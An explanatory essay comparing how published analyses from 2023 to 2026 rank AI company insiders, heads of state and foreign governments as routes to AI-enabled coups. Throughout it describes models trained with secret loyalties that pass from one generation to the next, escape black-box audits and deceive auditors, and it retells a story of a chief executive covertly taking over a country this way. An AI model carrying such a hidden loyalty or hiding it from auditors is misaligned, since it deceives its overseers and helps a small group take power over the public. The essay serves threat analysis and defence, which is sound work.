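# How Published Analyses Rank AI Company Insiders Among the Routes to Extreme Power

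## The routes to power and the analyses that compare them

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is one route to extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes the important decisions about everyone's future and cannot easily be removed. Between 2023 and 2026, research organisations, a careers charity, funders and forecasters wrote about who might bring this about. Most considered three kinds of actor: the people who run the companies building the most advanced AI, a country's own rulers and soldiers, and foreign governments. They disagree about which deserves the most worry, and many leave the question open. In all three cases humans end up in charge, unlike in an AI takeover, where AI systems seize power for themselves.

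In the insider route, leaders or staff of an AI company seize power. For example, a chief executive could replace most of the company's engineers with AI systems that obey only the chief executive, then order those systems to secretly build the same obedience into the next model. If the army bought that model to fly its drones, the chief executive could order the drones to turn against the army.

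In the state-led route, a country's head of state, officials or military seize power or entrench themselves in it. A president might win an election fairly, replace civil servants with AI systems that follow the president's orders even when they break the law, and use those systems to track and harass opponents until no rival can run. This would be an executive coup, or self-coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power.

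In the foreign route, another state uses AI to dominate a country or the world. A government with far better AI than its neighbours might disable their air defences overnight and then dictate terms. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likened such a contest to a war between humans and mice.

The routes overlap. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, includes a story set in 2030 in which the US government centralises AI development and appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI, has it plant a hidden loyalty in every later system, and finally uses the army's robots to surround the White House. He is a government appointee who uses a company insider's methods. A head of state could also demand unrestricted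 use of a company's best models on national security grounds, and a foreign intelligence service could tamper with a company's models before the army buys them. If a coup succeeded in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might go on to control the rest of the world, and people in other countries would then experience an insider coup as foreign domination.

### Why coups need people

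An ordinary coup requires some soldiers to drive the tanks and others to stay in their barracks. Afterwards, civil servants must keep collecting taxes and workers must keep turning up. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan, or wait to see who wins. According to Forethought, soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Still, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup where they could keep other forces from stepping in.

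Rulers already in office also depend on other people. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that every head of state has needed a coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might challenge the leader. Company leaders similarly depend on boards and senior executives. Amodei writes that present-day autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be.

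If AI can do these jobs, the dependence weakens or disappears. Robots that replace soldiers could obey one person without needing to be persuaded. AI systems that replace officials could run surveillance and censorship without clerks who might stall, and a company that has automated its research has fewer engineers who might spot a hidden change to a model and tell a journalist. A general strike would do little harm to the new ruler once machines did most of the work. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) uses the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show how many people a large undertaking has so far had to persuade. Forethought estimated that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

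Forethought sorts the resulting danger into three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system obeys one person or small group above the law. The second is secret loyalty, where that obedience is concealed. The third is exclusive access, where a small group has sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else has.

The change affects each actor differently. A president already commands an army but needs it to obey an unlawful order. A foreign state's soldiers will fight its enemies anyway, so it gains mainly from a wider lead over other armies. A chief executive has no army, so the insider route hardly exists without AI that can build or capture one, which may be why this route was discussed late.

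All of this depends on someone building systems that put obedience ahead of the law, not only on AI getting better. Forethought expects considerable pressure against building them, above all in government and the military. The worry is that a war scare or a determined head of state would overcome that pressure. The argument also concerns AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. Both kinds of loyalty matter mainly once armies and governments are using the systems.

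### What a ranking can mean

Someone who ranks one route first may mean at least four things: that it is the most likely, that it would do the most harm, that the fewest people are working on it, or that an extra year of work would help most there. These criteria can easily give different rankings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state-led seizure of power has a 6 per cent chance of happening and an insider seizure has a 2 per cent chance. The state-led route is more likely, but it may be less severe if insiders would more often end up ruling the whole world permanently. It is surely less neglected if thousands of lawyers and reporters already watch presidents while a few dozen people watch AI companies. Now suppose the two seizures would be equally bad, and a year's work could halve the insider risk but cut the state-led risk by only a tenth. The work would then do more good on the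 insider route, where it would lower the risk by 1 percentage point rather than 0.6.

Hadshar, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats these questions separately, under the headings of scale, neglectedness and solvability. The profile ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most readers, for now, to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly.

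Comparisons of severity also need to distinguish a coup from extreme power concentration. Hadshar notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a group that captured one might still be far from holding extreme power. Stead and Hobbs similarly require that the small group severely disempower a majority of people and that the new order sustain itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, which excludes a junta that falls after eighteen months.

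Among the texts here, only Amodei's ranks the actors explicitly. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and finally AI companies. Amodei calls this an order "of severity", but the stated criteria are access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression, which bear at least as much on who could gain extreme power and who would try as on how bad the result would be. The first entry also combines two routes, because AI-enabled rule by the Party is state-led for people in China and foreign for everyone else. Amodei worries about both. Amodei also heads an AI company and concedes that it is "somewhat awkward" to list AI companies at all. Ranking them first would have been more awkward, which may have influenced the order.

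A list is weaker evidence of what its author thinks. Cody Fenwick's short profile *AI-enabled power grabs* (2025), also published by 80,000 Hours, sets out three pathways: AI developers seize control, militaries stage coups, and political leaders make themselves autocrats. Fenwick lists developers first but attaches no meaning to the order. The pathways also don't each correspond to a single actor, since the military one can involve a hostile foreign government that has won the loyalty of the army's AI. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) also gives three pathways, but has "self-built hard power", in which a private group raises its own AI-controlled force, instead of a seizure by developers.

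Some analyses give only a partial ranking. Forethought's report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, but it does not rank the three against each other. On the narrower question of secret loyalties, it ranks leaders of AI projects ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

Stories are the weakest evidence of all, because counting how often a chief executive is the villain in them would be a poor way to find out how likely anyone thinks that is. Reeves is the villain of one story because the plot required someone who could combine all three risk factors. In Hadshar's scenario, executives of an invented company, Apex AI, gain three of nine seats on a government council and gradually steer it. Hadshar warns that the scenario is very stylised and that things could go in many other ways.

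### The discussion in 2023

Company leaders were minor figures in two of the overviews published in 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety, divided the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. It covered concentrated power under malicious use, after bioterrorism, deliberately unleashed AI agents and propaganda. There it presented the state as the main danger, because a government alarmed by terrorists might spy on everybody, restrict AI to a trusted minority and so slide into totalitarianism. Such a regime would no longer need millions of willing functionaries and could outlast its dictator.

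Hendrycks and colleagues devote one paragraph to corporations. They fear that companies with powerful AI would manipulate customers and gain enough political influence to drown out citizens' voices. This would be lobbying on an enormous scale by firms pursuing profit. They also note that the creators of such systems would have incentives to reinforce their own power, but this part of the paper doesn't describe anyone overthrowing a government, and the story that ends the discussion of malicious use is about bioterrorists.

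Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wrote more about company leaders in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), though its main subject was rogue AI. He wrote that superhuman AI could give unprecedented power to whoever controls it, "whether individuals, corporations, or governments". Governments might use it for surveillance, policing and weapons. Bengio also worried that the licensing rules and limits on open-source release then under discussion might leave only a few laboratories with the most dangerous systems, and that the people who controlled those laboratories might then hold far too much power. He didn't trust a single democracy with the technology either, since one political upheaval there could endanger everybody, so he proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories spread over several democracies.

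Both texts treat concentrated power largely as a side effect of guarding against something else. Bengio discusses individuals with "dangerously excessive power" but doesn't explain how they would turn it into control of a state. Two years later, Forethought described one way they could do this, through secret loyalties.

### The main texts from 2023 to 2026

By 2025 some authors were treating the seizure of power as a subject in its own right, though not all classified it the same way. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify power concentration as a "systemic" risk, which they describe as a threat that no single actor intended. Hendrycks and colleagues had classified it as deliberate misuse. The classification affects ranking, because asking which actor is the most dangerous is less useful if nobody intends the outcome.

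| Date | Author | What the text compares | Ranking or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Four sources of AI catastrophe; governments and corporations within the part on power | Lists governments and corporations without ordering them |
| September 2023 | Bengio | Rogue AI, with governments, companies and individuals as secondary concerns | Neither |
| April 2025 | Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Ways for a small group to stage a coup with AI | Names three likeliest actors, unordered; puts AI project leaders first for secret loyalties |
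| April 2025 | 80,000 Hours (Fenwick) | Three pathways to a seizure of power | Neither |
| April 2025, updated December 2025 | Hadshar for 80,000 Hours | Power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding | Ranks the whole problem against other world problems, not the routes against each other |
| September 2025 | Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks | Classifies risks by cause and severity, not by actor |
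| January 2026 | Amodei | Four kinds of actor that might seize power with AI | Explicit order, AI companies last; no probabilities |
| 2026 | Stead and Hobbs | Ways of acquiring power, disempowering people and entrenching the result | Neither; offers a framework for later assessment |

Several of these texts were not written independently. Fenwick acknowledges in a note that the short 80,000 Hours profile largely summarises Forethought's report. Hadshar co-wrote that report and wrote the longer profile, and Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on their drafts. Where these four agree, their agreement should count for much less than four independent judgements would.

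## Company leaders and rulers together: Forethought's 2025 report

Much of what later authors wrote about company leaders goes back to Forethought's April 2025 report. Its unranked list of the people most likely to seize power includes leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. An AI project here means any organisation that builds the most advanced systems, so its leader could be a chief executive or a government appointee.

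The report's argument is almost entirely about opportunity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make no claim about how many people in these positions would want to seize power, and they think the most plausible culprit starts out wanting something much smaller. In the scenario Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, someone who already has a good deal of influence might keep trying to double it, with a respectable reason for each step. This person notices only late in the process that taking over the country has become possible, and by then it may look like the responsible thing to do. His corporate example was Volkswagen, where a whole team had to cooperate in a fraud, writing software that made cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The same gradual process could happen to a chief executive or a president, so motive does little to distinguish them.

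### Assumptions

The AI in question outperforms top human experts at the things that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and hacking. It also does so using no more computation than a human brain. That second condition is where the estimate of millions or billions of copies comes from. Forethought took a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations a second at its disposal by 2030. It then divided this by estimates of the brain's own computation, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second:

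- 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or one million copies
- 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion copies

The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand. The report favours the upper end, but its argument also holds at lower estimates. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million people working on how to seize power. That assumes hundreds of millions of AI copies in total. With only a million copies, the same diversion would still provide ten thousand to work on strategy without rest, more than the number of people any plotter could trust with a secret.

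In early 2025 the authors thought AI this capable could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They also cited a survey of AI researchers whose combined median forecast fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition.

A single project far ahead of all others would make a coup much more likely, but Forethought sees a serious risk even with several companies at a similar level. The risk also exists in autocracies, where a ruler can use the same methods to remove any remaining limits on their power, but the proposed remedies are mostly meant for democracies.

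The argument also does not depend on whether developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. If they solve it, they can align a system to one person as easily as to the public good, and perhaps more easily. If they fail without realising it, somebody may stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be obedient, and rule until the AI takes over. Failure makes a coup much less likely only if it is visible, because few plotters would rely on a system they could see was unreliable. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he thought alignment would most likely turn out to be easy apart from small hiccups, which was one reason he had become more interested in human power grabs. A reader who expects alignment to fail could accept the whole account of how coups happen and still worry more about what the AI does afterwards.

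### Singular loyalty

If a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI, somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys. The government's leader is an obvious candidate, because leaders have legitimate authority. Forethought would prefer AI that follows the law and refuses unlawful orders from anyone, but this is hard to specify. Designers would have to decide how much legal risk the system should accept, and what it should do when authorities disagree about the law or when it lacks the information to judge. If they can't, they may settle for obedience. In a war or a pandemic, there may be little time for anyone to object.

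Armies already build their AI systems to carry out instructions, and the human operator is responsible for making sure the instructions are legal. This works for a tank, which can't do anything without a crew, but much less well for a robot that replaces the crew.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson said that current US law might allow the army to program its robots simply to obey the president as commander-in-chief. He thought this would violate the evident purpose of the Constitution, which limits the president's control over the armed forces. But its writers didn't have robot armies in mind, and he wasn't confident that the text ruled out such an army. A president could therefore ask for one in public and have lawyers defend the request.

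A chief executive can also demand singular loyalty, perhaps with less resistance, because fewer people in a private company are entitled to refuse. But this gives the executive a staff of obedient researchers, not an army. Generals fall in between because they command real forces but answer to the head of state. A robot division would obey a general against the president only if someone had designed the chain of command badly.

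Automation could also make coups harder. Davidson argued to 80,000 Hours that human soldiers can be effective and still refuse to join a coup, so it should be possible to build machines that do the same. Developers could eventually be more confident that a machine would refuse than that a soldier would, because a soldier's loyalty might not survive a corrupt and failing government. Whether automation makes coups easier or harder depends on who writes the machines' rules and how rushed they are.

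### Secret loyalty

Forethought judged that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected. Developers could train only crude deception into a model, and the work would have involved so many people that someone would have noticed. This could change as more capable models become better at hiding a loyalty, although detection methods would also improve. It could also change once AI systems do the research, because the employees who might have noticed would no longer be there.

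A secret loyalty planted in the models a company uses for its own research could pass from one generation of models to the next for years before it reached the army. Even careful testing before purchase might miss it, because the tampering would have happened long before, inside a company whose AI may be much better than the auditors'. A suspicious government could insist on a new model trained from scratch under close supervision. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this would be slow and expensive, and hard to justify in a race with rivals without evidence of tampering.

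There is some experimental support for the premise that such loyalties are hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built test models with hidden loyalties and found that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed them, while monitoring the training data reliably caught the tampering.

Forethought ranks leaders of AI projects first on the risk of secret loyalties, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI that obeys them. Government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries could also plant a loyalty in a model, but none of them controls the whole process of building one. A foreign government would have to hack its way in or recruit someone inside.

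The report covers foreign takeover only briefly because it is about people seizing a state from within. It mentions foreign rivals mostly as the reason governments automate their armies too quickly or centralize all AI development. The absence of a foreign power from its three most likely actors is therefore not evidence that the report treats foreign domination as unlikely.

### Exclusive access

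Exclusive access to advanced AI can be dangerous even before armies and governments rely on it. If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could use it to keep each other in check. The danger comes from some people having better AI than others, and Forethought expects such gaps to open both between projects and within them.

Cost is one reason AI development could become concentrated in a few projects. The report cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. AI is also expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer, and such markets tend towards monopoly. An intelligence explosion could quickly widen the gap between companies, because the first to automate its research would then improve faster than its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects to protect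 their work from foreign spies, and a US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The leader could then protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them.

Inside a project, safety rules might have the same effect. A company has good reasons to keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, but a chief executive may be able to claim an exemption. Automation then removes the researchers who needed access to do their jobs. Forethought noted that in April 2025 no rule required a company to disclose what its internal models could do, so outsiders might not know how far ahead the company was.

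The three factors also reinforce each other, in an order that suits a company leader. Obedient research systems can build secret loyalties into later models. Those models can then increase the leader's advantage by doing poor work for everyone else or giving opponents bad advice. A head of state who lacks loyal systems but has sole use of an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

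Forethought doesn't rank the actors on singular loyalty or exclusive access, but the arguments point to an advantage on each.

| Risk factor | Leaders of AI projects | Heads of state | Military officials | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Can impose it on the project's own AI workforce, but have no army | Often formally head the armed forces, and can present obedience as lawful | Command forces, but under the head of state | Heads of state |
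| Secret loyalty | Control how models are built and can replace the staff who might notice | Need help inside a project, and may not need secrecy | Need help inside a project | Leaders of AI projects, as Forethought states |
| Exclusive access | Get the newest models first | Can demand access or centralise development | Can demand access on security grounds | Leaders of AI projects, unless the government takes control |

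Military officials don't rank first on any of the three. They are among the most likely actors mainly because they already command soldiers, and that advantage shrinks as robots replace soldiers.

### Paths to a coup

Forethought describes four ways of using military AI to seize power, which differ in whom they favour. It also describes older methods that AI would make easier.

In the first scenario, the army deploys AI systems that give too much weight to one person's orders. This route suits a head of state or a senior officer. In the second, the army's AI systems are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely the leader of the project that built them.

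The third is hacking, which is open to anyone with far better cyber capabilities than the defenders. According to the report, a hacker might be able to break into a whole army at once if a single project's AI had designed most of the equipment in a hurry and reused the same software, because many systems would then share the same weaknesses. In the report's example, the hacker is a president who has kept the best cyber capabilities for a small circle of officials.

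The fourth is a rapid, secret build-up of a private force, the only one that doesn't need the army to have adopted AI first. A head of state might misuse military purchasing to create a personal guard. A company might grow into a huge manufacturer whose robot factories could switch to making weapons. In Forethought's illustration, the government tries to break up such a company as a monopoly, and the chief executive responds with force. Davidson acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that he knew of no private group that had ever developed a new technology and used it to seize a country. He thought AI might be different because it could do the research and staff the factories without human workers who might reveal the secret.

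None of these paths requires the plotter to control most of the army. On AXRP, Davidson explained why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. A government can survive even if most of its soldiers dislike it, because each expects the rest to defend it, and a small faction can win if everyone believes it has already won. Davidson concluded that if a tenth of an automated army were secretly loyal to one person and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough. A secret loyalty in one supplier's machines is therefore worrying even if that supplier provides only a small share of the army.

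AI could also assist traditional coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Job losses and disputes over the technology might cause the turmoil that tends to precede them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, much as oil revenue has made some governments less accountable. Most of what Forethought lists under this heading helps a sitting leader. Cheap AI labour would let a government use legal powers it now lacks the staff to use, and it could use them selectively against opponents. Obedient AI systems could also replace the people in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

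This political route may be slow. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how a US president could quickly get from winning elections to absolute control. Changing the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the agreement of most states, and senators serve six-year terms. A president might bypass these obstacles by setting up a rival legislature and pressuring judges to accept it, as happened in Venezuela. Or the president might use a strong political position to push through a careless automation of the army, then use that army to take absolute control. In that case, the president's route would also depend on robots, and a president would have less of an advantage over a chief executive than the long history of self-coups suggests.

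### Defences

Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider spread of information, access and authority. The proposals aimed mainly at company leaders include audits for secret loyalties, different human teams for different stages of development, and security that holds even against the most senior executives, whom Forethought considers the most significant threat. Those aimed mainly at heads of state and military officers include military AI that refuses illegal orders, control of that AI divided among many people, and contracts that stop a government from using a company's AI however it likes.

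Forethought's 2025 report accepts that people powerful enough to stage a coup could remove the safeguards first, but it says many would-be plotters are likely to be opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. It also notes that some safeguards need two parties to undo. For example, a president can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and a chief executive can't abolish a legislature's oversight. This protection works only while the company and the government remain separate and somewhat wary of each other.

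Having several AI companies is a good defence against insiders but a weaker one against rulers. Davidson suggested on AXRP that two independently built AI systems could audit each other, or that one could control a robot while the other could shut it down. But he said a handful of competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse a president who wanted AI without safeguards.

Merging the companies into a single national project might make development more careful and the project harder to steal from, but nobody outside it would be able to check its work, and every government system would depend on it. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Davidson was a little more open to it on AXRP. He thought a very well-designed national project could be safer than existing arrangements, because these do so little to restrain companies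 or presidents. He thought several regulated companies would be safer still.

### A chief executive against a president

On AXRP, Filan suggested that a company might be in a pretty good position because it could have both loyal AI and sole use of it. Davidson agreed about sole use, saying that a company has its newest models to itself by default, while a head of state would have to interfere substantially in their development to get the same access.

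Davidson thought that securing an AI's loyalty was harder for a company leader than for a president. A president can say openly that the army's AI ought to obey the president, but a chief executive has no such claim and must hide what the AI is really loyal to, possibly for years. Someone might invent a better test and run it on an old copy of the model. Employees might examine it with tools the plotter didn't expect, or find traces in the training records. Davidson supposed that a superintelligent system could eventually work out a safe plan, but that for most of an intelligence explosion, the best advice the plotter could get might be that the risk of getting caught was too high.

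Davidson added that the company would face a further obstacle because an army will have hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than thousands of armed copies of one chatbot. A disloyal general-purpose model would have to help design these systems so that they all remained under the plotter's control. Contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces already look for foreign tampering. Davidson didn't know whether a model could do this.

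Filan also objected that a company that can build an AI with a hidden loyalty has shown that AI can hide its loyalties, so its leader ought to worry that the AI is really loyal to itself. Davidson was mostly unconvinced, because the company would have better tests than outsiders, and teaching a system to deceive auditors on someone's behalf needn't give it goals of its own. But he accepted that a plotter would want to get the company's AI into the army faster than its competitors' AI, and that a leader who already feared losing control of the system would hesitate to do that. The same fear should restrain a president considering handing the army to AI, though a president may know less about the danger.

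Davidson said in summary that there were "things on both sides of the ledger". This is a reason not to rank the two routes, but it doesn't show that they are equally likely. He gave a rough figure of 10 per cent, which he called "very made up", for the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. That figure covered both routes and didn't divide the risk between them.

Davidson's own arguments seem to make the president a slightly more likely culprit than a company leader. He told Filan that singular loyalty could be enough for a president, without secret loyalties or a brilliant AI strategist. Exclusive access isn't enough for a company leader, who still has to gain military force by deceiving the army, hacking its systems or building another army. The president has to obtain the AI, but this is a smaller disadvantage than it first appears. Getting sole use of the best models would require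 a struggle with the companies, but a president might need only a purchase order and a compliant legislature to get robots that obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson also cited Hungary and Venezuela as precedents, since elected leaders there had dismantled the checks on their power. His only precedent for companies was the "banana republics", where rich American firms arranged coups in poor countries. In countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, he thought the ruler's position was so strong that the situation sometimes felt hopeless.

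However, a president who openly demands a personally loyal army alerts judges, legislators and generals, perhaps years in advance, and Davidson's comparison assumes that the president keeps defeating them. A chief executive who keeps the plan secret faces no organised opposition until it is too late to matter. The president's plan could fail publicly at many points, while the chief executive's depends heavily on a technical problem that may be impossible to solve, or may be easy for a sufficiently advanced AI. Because these uncertainties are so different, the two plans would have similar odds of success only by coincidence.

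Whether rulers or company leaders rank higher probably depends on what happens first. If armies automate while several companies have models of similar quality, the president has the advantage, because commanding the machines matters more than having the best AI. If one company pulls far ahead while armies still consist mostly of people, the president has no robots to command, and the company may be the only organisation able to build a force in secret. Forethought's report covers both situations without saying which is more likely, so it doesn't settle which group ranks higher.

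Company leaders and rulers may also work together. Wiblin suggested to Davidson on 80,000 Hours that the group with the best chance would combine a political movement with the company that ran the AI, and Davidson agreed. Davidson said that political legitimacy, money and the labour of superhuman AI complement one another, and that an allied president could decline to enforce the laws that would stop a company from building up a force. Such a coup would belong to both the insider route and the state-led route, so a ranking that counted it under only one would understate the other.

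## The case for ranking company insiders first

Company leaders have no army and no authority outside the company, but the case for worrying most about them is that they may not need either to gain extreme power. They will have the most capable AI before any government does, few people inside the company can stop them from using it, and almost nobody outside can see what they use it for. No analysis from 2026 appears to rank company insiders first outright, but several make parts of the argument.

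### Early access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies will use their most advanced systems themselves before anyone else can, and may never release some of them. The report calls this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence plans to make a safe superintelligence its only product, so it will presumably release nothing it builds before then.

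A few months' head start on a chatbot gives nobody much power, but it would matter more with AI that can do AI research. A company might then gain more by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling it, and selling it would give rivals the same help. Stix and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that a year later developers need only a third of the computing power to get the same performance. If a company's AI raises this to nine times a year, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. Its algorithms would be three times as efficient as those of a rival that started out equal after one year, and nine times as efficient after two, so its lead could keep growing even if it released nothing.

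Within the company, only a few people may have this lead. Stix and colleagues describe three levels of access: everyone at the company, selected teams, or just the leadership, which could mean the chief executive alone. Companies also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. They don't release these models because customers might misuse them. A chief executive could therefore have a model that is better than anyone else's and more obedient. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people within AI companies could use advanced internal models to launch large-scale cyberattacks or develop bioweapons.

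There are already small signs that a model can favour a particular person. While Stix and colleagues were writing, an xAI engineer appeared to confirm that the company had once instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spread misinformation. A 2026 conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither case shows that an executive was plotting anything, and both became public.

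### Weak checks on the chief executive

Companies usually guard against disloyal employees by having someone more senior watch them, which doesn't work for the most senior person. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. A board also has little reason to replace a chief executive whose company stays ahead of its rivals. Stead and Hobbs write that pressure from rival companies has often led to changes of leadership, but that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could remove this pressure.

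The law may also deter executives less than it deters their employees. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. Chief executives can authorise themselves to do a great deal, so this uncertainty probably helps them more than it helps engineers.

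Banerjee and Aarne cite as precedents Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the frauds at the blood-testing company Theranos and the energy company Enron. Leaders at these companies got other people to take part in the fraud, or at least not to stop it. But all three frauds came out, so they support the case for ranking insiders first only if AI replaces the employees who might have noticed or talked.

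Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states, not insiders, as the most likely to tamper with AI models, because states have large budgets, strong motives and a record of similar operations. They judge insiders "moderately likely" to do so. However, their insiders include any employee who has a grievance or takes foreign money, so this rating is weak evidence about chief executives. The ratings also cover tampering for any purpose. A foreign intelligence service that corrupted an American coding model might do enormous damage without gaining power over anyone.

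### What outsiders can see

By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. AI led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means AI did most of a task after a general request, while people supervised and approved the result. These figures come from Anthropic's own disclosures, as cited in a later Apollo Research report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The report adds that senior people, namely chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. As automation spreads, a company's leaders will therefore hold a growing share of whatever human control remains.

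Outsiders know these figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies disclose such information "voluntarily, sporadically", and that each uses its own measures. The reports that companies publish with new models don't cover how the companies use AI in their own research. Companies have recently shown interest in letting outside evaluators work inside them. But in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through.

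Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI systems escaping human control, not about executives. But a government that can't tell how far a company has automated its research probably also can't tell what the company's leaders are doing with the results.

Stix and colleagues connect this secrecy to coups. Until now, outsiders have been able to watch for rapid progress by tracking new datacentres and large chip purchases. If AI can speed up research through better software alone, a company might make huge advances on its existing hardware, with no visible sign. It could then acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis of a kind only states have had, without the checks democracies place on their own agencies.

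Stix and colleagues think this could end democratic rule in two ways. A government might come to depend so heavily on the company's AI that power shifts to the company without anyone planning it. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest system might begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps meaning no harm at first. They might leave no paper trail, because AI would replace human intermediaries.

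Stix and colleagues rely on the methods in Forethought's report for the last step, in which the plotters take control of the state, and several of those methods require an army that already depends on AI. Their argument about secrecy explains why nobody might intervene in time, but it doesn't explain how a company would defeat an army. The argument also isn't limited to companies, since Stix and colleagues say many of their concerns would remain if a government took over the leading projects. The person with early access might then be an official.

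Governments could also reduce the secrecy. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws and found that most could be read as covering systems a company uses only internally. If regulators read the laws that way and enforced them, company leaders would lose some of their advantage.

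### The chief executive as shogun

In October 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story in which the head of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, turns these advantages into control of a country. The story takes its timetable from the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, though no chief executive becomes dictator in either of that scenario's endings.

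By July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders that outperform any human. Its founder and chief executive hopes that AI will cure cancer and fix climate change, and he likes being in control. He expects the government to panic when it understands what OpenBrain has, and perhaps to nationalise the company. In August, with the White House increasingly alarmed, he decides to act while he still can. He orders his AI to make the company's next model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him, and leaves open whether he will ever use that loyalty. Kastner treats this as the decisive moment, after which the chief executive has essentially won without anyone else knowing.

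The government steps in too late, when Agent-4 is already loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive. The president creates a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee OpenBrain, and the chief executive loses his special access and has only one vote among several. But Agent-4 builds a successor with the same loyalty. In early 2028, the president merges the American AI projects into one, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Rival chief executives suspect a hidden loyalty and get permission to test for it, but they find nothing, and officials dismiss their complaints as envy. By the end of the year, the new AI is spreading through the economy, the government and the armed forces while quietly promoting OpenBrain's chief executive. One of his allies wins the presidential election and appoints him special adviser.

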